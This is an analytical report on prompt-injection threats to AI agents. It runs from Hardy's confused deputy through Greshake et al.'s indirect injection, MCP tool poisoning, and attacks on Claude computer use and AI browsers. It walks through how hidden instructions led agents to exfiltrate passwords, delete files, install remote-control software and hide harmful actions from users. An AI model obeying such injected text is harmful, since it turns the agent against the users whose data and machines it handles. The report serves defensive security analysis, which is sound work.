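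A developer planning to connect such a model to web pages had a much better reason to look for this vulnerability, but few developers were in that position in 2021. Wallace and colleagues had already described an attacker who edits a page, so the developer needed only to ask whether that attacker could now write a request. The question required no knowledge of adversarial examples, since @himbodhisattva reached a similar one by starting from SQL injection.

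## Describing what a new capability lets outsiders influence

Asking whether someone who edits a web page could now write a request on it only suits systems that read web pages. An analyst can ask a more general set of questions about any new capability, before anyone has attacked it:

1. What can the system now read, and who can write there?
2. Whose words does it treat as instructions?
3. What can it now do, and with whose permissions?
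4. What does it keep?
5. To whom does it pass things on?

The answers should describe how the system works, which may differ from how its designers expect people to use it. An email assistant reads whatever reaches the inbox, so anyone who knows the address can send it text, even if the designers had only colleagues in mind. The last two questions cover influence that lasts or spreads beyond where the text arrived. An outsider's words may affect a system weeks later if it saves notes, and may reach another program if the system sends its output there.

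The list resembles the scheme that Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use in *From Thinker to Society*. They divide an agent into perception, reasoning, memory and action, give each its own attack surface, and treat networks of agents as a further stage. They hold that each expansion of capability brings "unpredictable new threats". That may be true of particular attacks, but working out who gains influence over what is a more modest task, and most of it can be done from a description of the system alone.

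### Older ideas behind the questions

The question about permissions goes back to an incident that Hardy described in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). It happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers who used its compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run, could name a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare also wanted the compiler to record statistics, so it gave the compiler permission to write files in the compiler's own directory, which also held the billing records. A customer named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it.

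The customer had no right to change that file, but the compiler did. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it drew authority from both the customer and the company and could not specify which it was using for a particular write. The code for debugging output was correct when it was written, and "became wrong" when Tymshare added the permission. Noticing this would have required examining every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. The lesson for AI systems is to ask the questions again whenever a capability changes, even if the rest of the code stays the same.

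Hardy's remedy was a "capability" in an older, technical sense, a token that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. Customers would give the compiler a token for their own output file, but would have none for the billing file. Such tokens would help only partly with a language model. They can keep an agent away from files it doesn't need, but an email assistant needs authority over its user's mail and might still use that authority at a stranger's request.

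The question of whose instructions a model will obey arises because prompts mix commands and data, which is also the cause of SQL injection. In September 2022, Willison's *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* quoted a programmer who objected to that comparison because defences against SQL injection correct a mistake in syntax, and a prompt has no formal syntax to correct. Analysts therefore can't tell whose instructions a model will obey by reading the code around it. They have to test the model, and retest it after each upgrade, because, as Willison warned, a new version may interpret the same prompt differently.

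Security specialists also trace untrusted input through a program to see which sensitive actions it can affect. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk) connects this to Hardy's problem. It formally defines when a program is free of confused deputy attacks and relates that definition to information-flow integrity, which requires that untrusted data not influence how a program uses its trusted powers. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, draws the same idea as a graph that runs from something an attacker controls, such as a web page, through the model's output to a harmful action. Each link records what the attacker needs for that step to work, and the graph marks where a check could break the chain.

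### Counting the routes

Suppose outsiders can write to *m* of the sources a system reads, and the system can take *n* sensitive actions. Text from any of those sources might influence any of those actions, so there are up to *m* × *n* routes to review. Each new source adds *n* routes, and each new action adds *m*.

A developer might build a tool that summarises web pages for its user, then let it read, send and delete email, and later let it read invitations and change events in a calendar.

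| Version | Sources outsiders can write to | Sensitive actions | Routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summariser alone | 1 (web pages) | 1 (giving a summary) | 1 |
| With email only | 2 (web pages, incoming email) | 3 (giving a summary, sending email, deleting email) | 6 |
| With calendar only | 2 (web pages, invitations) | 2 (giving a summary, changing an event) | 4 |
| With both | 3 | 4 | 12 |

A team that reviewed only the email feature would find five new routes, and a team that reviewed only the calendar would find three. With the original route, that makes nine of the finished product's twelve. The other three cross between the features: from an incoming email to a changed event, from an invitation to a sent email, and from an invitation to a deleted email. Zhang and colleagues argue that the most dangerous threats often arise where components meet, and separate reviews are likely to miss those.

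The product is an upper limit, because a design can rule routes out. If the software never let the model send email after reading a web page in the same session, eleven routes would remain. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for indirect prompt injection, also had fewer usable combinations than possible ones. Its 40 tasks and 56 attacks allowed up to 2,240 pairings for each model, but the researchers ran an attack only where the task offered a suitable place to put it, and they tested no model on more than 1,977 pairings.

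Memory can make the number of routes grow faster. If outsiders' text can end up in saved notes, the notes count as an action when the system writes them and as a source when it reads them back. Adding such notes to the summariser would give 4 × 5 = 20 routes.

The total also depends on whether the analyst counts similar items separately, such as emails and their attachments. It is more useful for comparing one product before and after a change than for comparing two products. Some routes are more serious than others. A misleading summary shown to one person may do little harm, but a sent email can't be taken back.

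Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, offers a quick way to find routes that could leak data, by checking whether a system combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a means of sending information out. The original summariser had no access to private data. The email feature alone supplies all three, since the inbox is private, strangers can write to it, and the system can send messages. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had reported such leaks since April 2023, and notes that vendors usually responded by blocking the means of sending data out. In this report's terms, they removed an action because they could not make the model ignore the source.

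Willison's trifecta covers only data theft. Deleting an email or moving a meeting can hurt the user without any data leaving, so a system that passes his test still needs a full count of what outsiders can influence.

### The questions applied to January 2022

When instruction-following models became OpenAI's default in January 2022, most of the five questions would have had unremarkable answers. The model read a single string of text, which outsiders could influence only if a developer's product inserted their words. It had no tools and could only return text, under the developer's account. It kept nothing between requests. Its output went to the developer's software, which might show it to one person or publish it. All of this was also true of the original GPT-3. The count for a typical product was one source, one action and one route.

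The answer to the question about instructions changed once the model followed requests in plain language. An analyst would then have had to write that the model might treat anyone's words as instructions if they reached the prompt, which is the basic idea of prompt injection. Counting routes would not have revealed this, because the number of routes had not changed.

This closely parallels the case of Hardy's compiler. Developers had already written templates that joined a task to a stranger's text, and OpenAI then made a change elsewhere that made those templates riskier. The templates already carried some risk before the change, since Selvi's tests later showed that an attacker could also redirect a model that worked from examples alone.

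The analyst could not have known how often attacks would succeed, whether further training would fix the problem, or how soon developers would connect such models to inboxes. Because outsiders had only one route of influence, and it ended in a piece of text, a busy analyst might reasonably have noted the risk and moved on.

Another fair objection is that prompt injection itself taught people to ask whose words a model obeys. The confused deputy problem would not have made that question urgent in January 2022, because a deputy is dangerous when it has permissions that the person asking lacks, and these models had almost none. SQL injection was the better guide, as @himbodhisattva's question showed that May. The fact that the questions find prompt injection is therefore weak evidence that they would find the next class of vulnerability.

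### Do more capable models obey outsiders more often?

The questions show where an outsider could have influence, but not whether an attack would work. In 2022 there was some reason to fear that attacks would work better as models improved, because a model that is better at following instructions might also be better at following an outsider's instructions.

*Ignore Previous Prompt* reported results consistent with this fear. Perez and Ribeiro attacked 35 sample applications running on five GPT-3 models. Attempts to replace the task succeeded 13.8% of the time on the smallest model and 58.6% on text-davinci-002, the most capable. The rate didn't rise steadily in between, and was 29.5% on the second smallest model but 23.8% on the next one up. The biggest jump, from 30.5% to 58.6%, came between two versions of the largest model, so size alone probably doesn't explain the rise.

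The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse, produced more systematic evidence. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a winning entry that told models to repeat or capitalise sentences and not to follow any instructions inside them. The last sentence contained a command. The researchers measured loss, which is higher when a model gives the correct output a lower probability.

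The smallest models had high loss because they could not do the task at all. Loss fell as models grew, until training used about 10²¹ arithmetic operations, and then rose again in every series of models tested. At large scale, loss was highest in series trained further on human judgements of their answers, which is how OpenAI and Anthropic taught models to follow instructions. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the larger models had begun to obey the command. Loss alone can't fully establish this, because it also rises when a model only becomes more confident in a wrong answer. They also warn that a trend among small models may reverse in larger ones.

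The main measurements from 2025 and 2026 do not support the 2025 claim by Sandoval and colleagues that newer research had confirmed the link, with larger models still more vulnerable to sophisticated attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports a public competition with about 1.8 million attacks on 22 models. More capable models tended to be slightly harder to attack, but there were so many exceptions that the researchers saw "minimal to no consistent correlation". GPT-4.5, for example, was far larger than GPT-4o and did better on tests of ability, but its resistance to attack did not differ proportionally.

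Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a later competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and, in most scenarios, also hid it from the user in its reply. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks tended to succeed less often against models that scored higher on a test of hard science questions, but the correlation was weak (−0.31) and, with only 13 models, could easily be due to chance.

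The developer made more difference than the model's capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had similar science scores, but attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often. Within Anthropic's Claude family, more capable models were safer. Dziemian and colleagues treat the success rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks, because the attackers could see the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for.

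The INFUSE results from October 2026 also suggest that a model's general knowledge score is a poor guide to its vulnerability. The correlation between those scores and attack success was −0.28. Attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time on GPT-5, 12.6% on the newer GPT-5.4 and 8.4% on the much smaller GPT-5-Nano. Release dates are no better a guide. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) reports that an attack worked 97% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 96% on the much newer GPT-4.1 mini, but never on Claude Haiku 4.5.

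Both the old and new results make sense if capability matters mainly at the bottom of the range. The weakest models in 2022 would then have had low attack success rates because they could not follow an inserted request. Above that level, the developer's training seems to matter more. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) fits this account. In one family of models, attack success rose to 47.0% at 7 billion parameters and then dipped to 42.5% at 14 billion. Attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time against a model of similar size from another developer that was equally good at the ordinary task.

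A low rate can therefore mean either that a model resisted the attack or that it failed to complete the task. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), which tested models on injections found on real web pages, warns that some models avoided an attack only because they failed to produce a usable answer. Small models were still the most susceptible in that study, at 4.2% against 1.2% for large ones. In INFUSE, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, 3.2%, but only because a spending limit cut its runs short.

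Some developers have made progress. According to The Decoder, attackers given 15 attempts per scenario on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan broke Anthropic's Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8, and no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. But progress on one test does not necessarily carry over to others. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on the Gray Swan benchmark, though it scored between two of the company's earlier models on coding and computer-use safety tests.

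Whether an attack succeeds can depend as much on the setting as on the model. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. Through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards, and a series of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. The attacker's aim also matters. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), a study of AI-written compliance documents, found that attempts to override Claude Sonnet 5's task always failed, but attempts to make it falsify information succeeded 45% of the time.

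Greater capability can also make a successful attack worse without making it more likely. In INFUSE, GPT-5 often treated injected instructions as a normal part of the job and carried them out alongside the user's task. It still completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, and a user who got the expected result would have had little reason to look for anything else.

A low success rate in one setting is therefore a poor reason to exclude a route. Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. On that assumption, the analyst ranks routes by the damage an attack could cause and uses measured success rates to decide which to test first.

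## Tool use: from web search to shared tool protocols

Models gained tools in stages, two of which are documented well enough to compare. Microsoft connected a chatbot to web search in February 2023, and about two weeks later researchers described how outsiders could exploit such connections. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools, in November 2024, and the first published study of instructions hidden in a tool's description came four months later. An analyst could have found both problems by asking who could write the text a model reads.

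### The first tests of indirect prompt injection

Microsoft launched Bing Chat on 7 February 2023. The first version of *More than you've asked for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023), the paper on indirect prompt injection, followed on 23 February. The researchers had access to few commercial products, so they did not yet test Bing and instead built a chat program from OpenAI's text-davinci-003 model and LangChain, an open-source library that several companies were already using. The program could search the web, read the page its user had open, fetch other pages, send email and read an address book. Each tool returned material that the researchers had prepared, and none reached the outside world.

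One attack used an instruction hidden in a mock encyclopedia page about Albert Einstein. The instruction took up 34 of the 1,865 tokens in the model's input, or 1.8%. Before answering the user's question, the model ran a search that the attacker had chosen, which returned a longer set of instructions. It then answered the question in a pirate accent, as the attacker wanted.

Four more attacks showed what an outsider could gain. The first instructed the model to coax users into revealing their real names so that it could leak them through search queries. The model often ignored this instruction until the researchers had it repeat the command in its own reply, which kept the command in the conversation. In the second, a model already under the attacker's control checked the attacker's server for new instructions whenever the user typed something. In the third, a model with a simple notebook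 saved part of an attack, behaved normally after a reset, and fell under the attacker's control again when the user asked about their last conversation. In the fourth, an email assistant read a malicious message and forwarded it to everyone in the address book.

The sixth attack targeted GitHub Copilot, a real product that suggests code to programmers. A comment in one open file changed what Copilot suggested in another, but the effect was much weaker in larger programs.

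Greshake and colleagues reported no success rates for these attacks, and they found that the model often lost track of the attacker's goal. They also acknowledged that they could not check whether most commercial products were vulnerable.

They had an answer for Bing within a week. Willison described their attack in *Indirect Prompt Injection on Bing Chat*, a post dated 1 March 2023. The attack made the chatbot seek out personal information and pass it on. According to the revised paper, they used files on their own computers so that no other user's chatbot would read the planted text. They reported the weakness to Microsoft and OpenAI.

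Bing had already done something similar by accident. A user had written a critical post about the chatbot, and when someone asked Bing to look that user up, it read the post and gave hostile replies.

The paper came out 16 days after Bing Chat and four weeks before 23 March 2023, when OpenAI announced plugins, which let ChatGPT use other companies' services. Counting from Bing makes the discovery look slightly faster than it was, because someone could have found the weakness in earlier products. Companies had already deployed programs built with LangChain, and Copilot already copied text from nearby files into its prompts.

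### Scoring the paper's predictions

To count as a prediction, a statement must be dated, give a cause and be possible to prove wrong. The paper by Greshake and colleagues meets the first two conditions, since it appeared on 23 February 2023 and attributed its attacks to models that treat retrieved text as instructions. Its statement that even attacks with a low chance of success could do significant harm fails the third, because no later event could contradict it. The demonstrations don't count either, because the researchers already knew the results. Their claim that the same things would happen to systems they had not tested, such as later models and products with their own safeguards, meets the third condition because it could have turned out to be false.

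*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026; not the team behind *From Thinker to Society*) reviews how threats changed as models began to act through tools. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sorts 116 papers by the part of an agent they concern and by how long an attack takes to have its effect.

| Predicted consequence | In a laboratory | In a real product |
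|---|---|---|
| Theft of users' data | February 2023, unreliably | Bing Chat, March 2023; later ChatGPT plugins, Slack AI and Microsoft 365 Copilot |
| Slanted or false answers | February 2023, but only as a change of accent | Bing Chat, later in 2023; afterwards ChatGPT's search |
| Persistence in saved notes | February 2023; 98.2% success at planting notes in a 2025 test | Chu describes a case but gives no date or victim |
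| Spread from one model to another | February 2023, by email | Zhang and colleagues class attacks between agents as still emerging in 2026 |
| Remote control | February 2023, with a model the attacker already controlled | A flaw that let attackers run code through Cursor, a coding tool, comes close |

Data theft is the clearest success. *ChatGPT Plugins*, a post on the security blog Embrace the Red, showed an outsider extracting text from earlier in a real ChatGPT conversation. It also showed a planted instruction making ChatGPT call a second plugin to search for flights on Expedia. EchoLeak, a later flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity, let an attacker take data without the user clicking on anything.

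Later results also supported the prediction about false answers. For the revised paper, the researchers got Bing Chat to deny that Einstein had won a Nobel Prize and to refuse to use *The New York Times* as a source. Zhang and colleagues report that hidden text on web pages has since manipulated ChatGPT's search results.

The predictions about persistence and spread are harder to score because they depended on products that mostly did not exist yet. Greshake and colleagues thought developers would probably give models some lasting storage, but they could have been wrong. They also suggested that attackers might hide instructions in images, which nobody had yet explored. The revised paper reports some success with this on LLaVA, a small model that can read images. None of the researchers had access to the version of GPT-4 that could read them.

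The evidence is mixed on Greshake and colleagues' prediction that larger models with room for longer inputs would follow an attacker's instructions more reliably. Zhang and colleagues cite the BIPIA benchmark, in which a model's capability and its vulnerability to indirect injection had a correlation of 0.64. The large public competitions of 2025 and 2026 did not confirm this relationship.

Most of these consequences were easy to infer from the cause. For example, a model that obeys strangers and can send email can send email for strangers. The researchers worked out the consequences mainly by listing what the program could do and asking what an outsider would want from each ability. Their limited access to products did little to hinder them.

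### How a tool's description becomes an instruction

Before MCP, developers usually had to write a separate connection for each pairing of an application and a tool. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (25 November 2024) said that every new data source required its own custom work. With *N* applications and *M* tools, developers might need *N* × *M* connections. With a shared standard, each application and each tool needs only one, for a total of *N* + *M*. Ten applications and 100 tools would need 110 connections instead of 1,000.

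In MCP, a program called a server offers tools to an application. When the application requests a list of tools, the server returns each tool's name, a description of what it does, and the format of its inputs. The application then typically adds the descriptions to the model's prompt so that the model can select a tool, which means the server's author has written part of the prompt.

This makes a tool's description untrusted content whenever the server comes from a stranger, even if the tool itself does nothing harmful. A user who installs a calculator may see only its name and a summary, while the model reads the full description.

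Tool descriptions are also harder to defend against than web pages. A model that summarises a page can, in principle, ignore every instruction on it, but it can't ignore a tool's description, because the description is supposed to explain how to use the tool. A model that checked authority properly would have to accept a description's guidance about its own tool and reject any instructions about other tools or the user's files.

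LangChain was already putting tool descriptions into the prompt for Greshake and colleagues' chat program in February 2023, but the researchers controlled that program and everything it read. MCP, introduced in 2024, made it easy for strangers to write the descriptions.

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025), published on 1 April, named the problem "tool poisoning". Invariant, which sells security software for agents, tested Cursor with a tool that supposedly added two numbers. Hidden instructions in the tool's description led Cursor's agent to read files containing passwords and login keys and send them to the tool as an extra input. Cursor asked the user for approval first, but its dialog box did not show the whole input, so the stolen key was not visible.

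In a second experiment, the researchers connected Cursor to a trusted email tool and a malicious calculator. The calculator's description redirected every email to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient and never used the calculator. Separate reviews of the two tools would miss this attack, because the description came from one server and the other sent the email.

Invariant also pointed out that a server could change a tool's description after the user had approved it. Publishers of software packages can change their code in the same way, and Invariant recommended a similar defence. The application records a fingerprint of the approved description and refuses to run the tool if its description no longer matches.

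These were demonstrations on a single application, and Invariant had products to sell. But later testing supports the main finding. MCPTox, a benchmark from August 2025, found that poisoned descriptions succeeded 72.8% of the time against OpenAI's o1-mini.

Invariant described tool poisoning as a specialised form of indirect prompt injection. By the design test it is a variant, because it has the same cause. Greshake and colleagues had similarly written in their revised paper that it was a "grey area" whether they had found a completely new vulnerability, since people already knew that prompts could easily steer a model.

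### From release to attack study to government framework

MCP had been public for 127 days when Invariant published its notice. Zhang and colleagues give the interval as five months, which is right by calendar month, though 127 days is closer to four. Both figures measure the time until someone published the attack, and others may have known of it earlier.

*LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2023) gave a more general warning in September 2023, well before MCP existed. It studied ChatGPT's plugins and argued that users could not implicitly trust plugins from third parties. It also noted that plugins communicate with the model in natural language, which the model can interpret imprecisely. A tool's description is natural language written by a third party, so the warning applies to it directly. The paper's final version (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2024) appeared on 16 October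 2024, less than six weeks before Anthropic announced MCP. It reported real plugins that showed the potential for the kinds of attack it outlined.

Governments took longer. According to Zhang and colleagues, Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, issued the first government framework for AI agents in January 2026, 14 months after MCP's release. NIST started an initiative on agent standards the following month.

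The 14-month figure is accurate but easy to misread. Singapore's framework covers agents in general, and agents existed before November 2024, so the delay between the technology and the first government response was longer than 14 months. We also can't tell from the framework's publication whether anyone's agent became safer.

Zhang and colleagues compare the interval with those for earlier technologies and conclude that it is short in absolute terms. They count six years from the first account of SQL injection, in 1998, to the first top-ten list of web weaknesses from OWASP, a non-profit security organisation. They count about seven years from the iPhone to OWASP's list for mobile apps, and about four from the Mirai attack on internet-connected devices to rules for such devices.

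OWASP published a top-ten list for agents in December 2025. That was 13 months after MCP's release, compared with seven years for phones, and eight months after Invariant's notice, compared with six years for SQL injection. By this measure the response was much faster than before, but the comparisons don't all measure the same thing, because OWASP is not a government and the SQL count starts with an attack, whereas the MCP count starts with a product. Zhang and colleagues argue that the delay may still matter more in practice, because the number of ways to attack agents grew so quickly. MCP had grown from a few example servers to more than 10,000 public ones by December 2025.

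### What MCP's designers warned about

In MCP's launch specification (Model Context Protocol, 2024), the designers told developers to treat tools as arbitrary code execution, meaning that a tool might run any program. Applications had to get the user's explicit consent before using a tool, and users were supposed to understand what each tool did. The designers admitted that the protocol itself could not enforce any of this.

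Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2024), the page that defines how tools work, gives more detailed advice. It recommends that applications show users the inputs to a tool before sending them, to prevent data theft, and check the tool's results before passing them to the model. If Cursor had fully followed the advice about inputs, a careful user could have spotted the login key in Invariant's first experiment.

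The page defines the description as "human-readable" and includes no similar warning about the harm it could do to a model that reads it. The designers had considered malicious code, inputs that leaked data and untrustworthy results, but they seem to have thought of the description as documentation for people. The page also describes how a server can announce that its list of tools has changed, but does not call for the application to seek approval again.

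The first revision, on 26 March 2025, dealt with the problem more directly. Among other changes, the Model Context Protocol (2025) project added an authorisation system and labels, called annotations, that let a server mark a tool as read-only or destructive. According to a copy of the revised text kept by Glama (2025), a website for MCP users, applications should distrust "descriptions of tool behavior such as annotations" unless they come from a trusted server.

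That was six days before Invariant's notice. The new sentence can be read as covering the whole description or only the labels. Either way, it left developers with a practical difficulty, because the model still had to read the description to use the tool.

The designers had discussed whether a server might provide false information. In a post about the labels, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project recalls that one of MCP's creators, Justin Spahr-Summers, asked during the review how an application could use a label it couldn't trust. Another contributor, Basil Hosmer, thought applications should ignore every label from an untrusted server, including the tool's title. Both worried that applications would rely on false information. Tool poisoning is a different danger because the model may act on a server's text even if the application ignores it.

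### Why one problem surfaced sooner

The difference in timing is smaller than it first appears. Greshake and colleagues published 16 days after Bing Chat launched, and Invariant published 127 days after MCP launched. If we instead count warnings published before a product launched, Greshake and colleagues anticipated ChatGPT plugins by four weeks, and Iqbal and colleagues anticipated MCP by 14 months. In the MCP case, only the application of the warning to tool descriptions came late.

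In February 2023 prompt injection had been widely known for only five months, and few people worked on it. By late 2024 it was an established field with its own surveys and benchmarks, so a shortage of researchers is a poor explanation for the delay. Those researchers had learned to look at web pages, emails and documents, where the known attacks came from. They were less likely to check a tool's description, which looks like part of the software and arrives when the user installs the tool, before any task has begun.

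The lack of products to test also explains little of the delay. Greshake and colleagues did their research without one, and MCP was easier to study than Bing because Anthropic released it openly. Anyone could have written a malicious server on the day of release and connected it to their own application.

Products may still have influenced the timing of the discovery by giving people a reason to look for vulnerabilities. MCP started with a small number of example servers, so at first a typical user had few third-party tools to install. Invariant published its findings when, in its words, MCP was "taking over the AI agent landscape". The discovery of prompt injection had followed the same pattern in 2022.

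The warnings from MCP's designers probably mattered as well. Greshake and colleagues examined everything the model read because they started from the idea that retrieved text could act as code. MCP's designers started from the risk that a tool could run code, so they asked for consent before the tool ran. Consent doesn't help much against a poisoned description, because the model has read it before the user approves anything. In Invariant's second experiment, the user could have approved only the trusted email tool and still lost the email.

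This explanation relies on what the designers published. Some of them may have recognised the problem and left it to the companies that build applications, as they did with consent. The 127 days may also have been a normal time for a small company to notice, test and write up a weakness in a new standard. With only two cases, it is hard to rule out chance.

### Real attacks through tools

Publishing the attack did not lead to a quick fix. By March 2026 MCP's contributors had made five proposals for new labels, but the project conceded that no label can make a model resist injected instructions, and that a malicious server can describe a destructive tool as harmless. It also reported that most applications still trust a server because the user chose to install it. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the changes in the July revision, including stricter checks on login credentials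 and new rules for storing lists of tools. None of them changes how far an application should trust a tool's description, or requires it to check that an approved description has stayed the same.

The project's March post instead emphasises combinations of tools. It cites a demonstration in which researchers put malicious text in a Google Calendar event. An agent read the event through an MCP calendar server and could then act on the text with a separate tool that ran code on the user's computer. Neither tool was malicious, and the project concluded that the risk comes from the session as a whole, since users routinely combine tools from several servers.

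There is now good evidence that criminals use indirect prompt injection. Zhang and colleagues report that Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, confirmed attacks in the wild and documented 22 techniques. They also list the Slack AI case as real-world exploitation, but it is weaker evidence because it began as a security company's demonstration.

Chu's survey overstates its evidence that attackers are actively exploiting agents' tools and the wider market in them. It cites two events as confirmation. The first is an espionage campaign, disclosed by Anthropic, in which the spies misused the tools of an AI they operated themselves rather than hijacking someone else's agent. The second is ShadowPrompt, a weakness in a browser extension for Claude, but a weakness can exist without anyone having used it against a victim.

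Some of the most serious MCP flaws don't depend on which instructions a model follows. In July 2025, researchers disclosed a flaw in mcp-remote, a connecting program with more than 437,000 downloads, that let an attacker run code on the user's machine. The flaw was rated 9.6 out of 10 for severity. By the design test, it belongs to an older class of vulnerability, even though the spread of AI tools exposed so many people to it.

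There is less evidence that criminals have used poisoned descriptions. Zhang and colleagues' timeline of MCP security runs from the protocol's release to February 2026 and lists software flaws, a benchmark, policy documents and Invariant's disclosure, but no attack on a real user. Chu's survey attributes every tool-use attack it covers to misplaced trust, but it largely excludes company reports and blog posts, where criminal use of poisoned descriptions would probably be reported first, as tool poisoning itself was.

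## Computer control, memory and messages between agents

Since models began to use tools, developers have also let them operate a computer's mouse and keyboard, keep notes from one conversation to the next, and exchange messages with other models. Greshake and colleagues had already explored some of the dangers in experiments published in February 2023. In one, an attack saved in a notebook returned after a reset. In another, an assistant forwarded an email to a whole address book. But the three capabilities differ in how clearly the developer warned of the danger and how soon somebody demonstrated it.

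### Anthropic's release of computer use

Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) announced the public beta of "computer use" on 22 October 2024. A developer gives the model, Claude, a task and a screenshot. As Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* explains, Claude counts how many pixels the cursor must move to reach the right place. It replies with a click or some typing, the developer's software carries out that step, and Claude receives a new screenshot. Developers had previously built special tools for the model, but Claude could now use ordinary programs made for people.

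Claude was not yet very good at controlling a computer. Using only screenshots, it completed 14.9% of the everyday computer tasks in OSWorld, compared with 7.7% for the next-best model. According to Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum*, people completed about 72%, and Claude's score rose to 22% when it was allowed 50 steps instead of 15.

The new capability greatly increased what outsiders could influence. Claude could read whatever appeared on the screen and do almost anything that the account it was using allowed. In a later post on browser agents, Anthropic gave much the same two reasons for the added risk: any page, embedded document or advertisement might carry instructions, and the agent could take many different actions. The count of routes therefore rises because there are both more sources and more actions. An analyst can't list all the sources in advance, because the agent opens new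 pages as it works.

On the day it released computer use, Anthropic warned developers that Claude would sometimes follow commands in a web page or image even when they conflicted with the user's instructions, and advised keeping Claude away from sensitive data and actions. *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability* (Willison, 2024) quotes this warning, which appeared in both the documentation and the notes for the sample program. In the model card, Anthropic recommended a dedicated virtual machine (a simulated computer separate from the user's own), limited internet access, and human supervision of sensitive tasks.

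Anthropic described its own defences more narrowly. The model card defines prompt injection as an attack by a malicious user, and reports that the new models were better at recognising hostile prompts from users. When a model controls a computer, the attacker is more likely to be a stranger who wrote a web page, and the user is the victim. The risks Anthropic listed from its red teaming of computer use included creating accounts and distributing content on a large scale, which a dishonest customer might also do. The company knew about hostile pages, since its documentation described them accurately.

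Anthropic knew about the weakness but judged it better to introduce computer use while its models did not yet pose catastrophic risks. Its stated reason was that it could then start dealing with safety problems before the stakes were too high, though people can disagree with that judgement.

### Two demonstrations within three days

The first firmly dated demonstration came two days after the release. In *Indirect Prompt Injection of Claude Computer Use*, a post for the security company HiddenLayer, Martin (2024) described a user who asked Claude to open a PDF and follow its set-up instructions. An attacker had added an instruction to delete every file on the computer. Claude recognised the danger and stopped. Martin then disguised the command and added text claiming that the machine was for security testing, and Claude deleted the files.

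Johann Rehberger, who runs the security blog Embrace The Red, used a web page. His post *ZombAIs* recounts that Claude ran a command from the page at the first attempt but resisted fetching a program from an untrusted address. Rehberger then tried an ordinary request to download and open a supposed support tool. Claude clicked the link, searched for the file when it could not find it at first, gave it permission to run and launched it. The program gave Rehberger remote control of the computer. Willison (2024) linked to the post on 25 October, so it appeared at most three days after the release.

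Claude refused a suspicious download and a command that would obviously destroy files, but accepted a polite request that led to the same kind of harm. It seems to have judged instructions partly by how dangerous they looked. A model that also reliably checked whether the writer had the authority to give these instructions would have rejected them all, including the polite request. By the design test, computer control gave prompt injection a new route and did not create a new class of vulnerability.

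Neither researcher reported a success rate, and both ran their attacks on test machines. A developer who followed Anthropic's advice might have lost a disposable virtual machine rather than personal files. But Martin pointed out that the precautions also limited the feature's usefulness.

The discovery was quick because researchers already knew so much. Rehberger had spent the summer publishing similar attacks on other companies' chatbots and needed only to try the idea on a new product. Willison said the result should surprise nobody who had been paying attention. Anthropic had named the weakness in advance, described how an attack would arrive and suggested precautions, but it had no way to make the model reliably ignore a stranger's instructions.

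Two years later, in October 2026, Anthropic's documentation, *Computer use tool*, still carried nearly the same warning. Anthropic had added classifiers, programs that scan each screenshot for possible injections and prompt Claude to check whether an instruction came from the user. But the company still told developers that the original precautions remained important.

Human supervision has become harder to arrange because Claude can now return several actions in one reply, such as a click, some typing and another click. A single reply may complete the whole job, so Anthropic advises developers who want a person to confirm important actions to ask before each step.

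### AI browsers

In 2025 and 2026 companies built the same ability into web browsers. An AI browser has an assistant that reads pages, opens tabs, fills in forms and clicks on the user's behalf. The main precaution of 2024, keeping the AI away from sensitive data, no longer made much sense because people want the assistant to work in their email, calendar and other accounts.

Developers have relied more on training the models and asking users for approval. Anthropic released its browser extension, Claude for Chrome, as a research preview and later reported significant progress in resisting injections. In the tests on Opus 5 described earlier, every browser attack failed.

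However, outside researchers kept finding ways to attack AI browsers. In June 2026, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company LayerX had got several AI browsers, including Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, to bypass their safeguards. In July, *Yet another research breaks the hype bubble for AI browsers* (Priyadarshini, 2026) described tests of seven popular AI browsers, four of which disclosed personal data.

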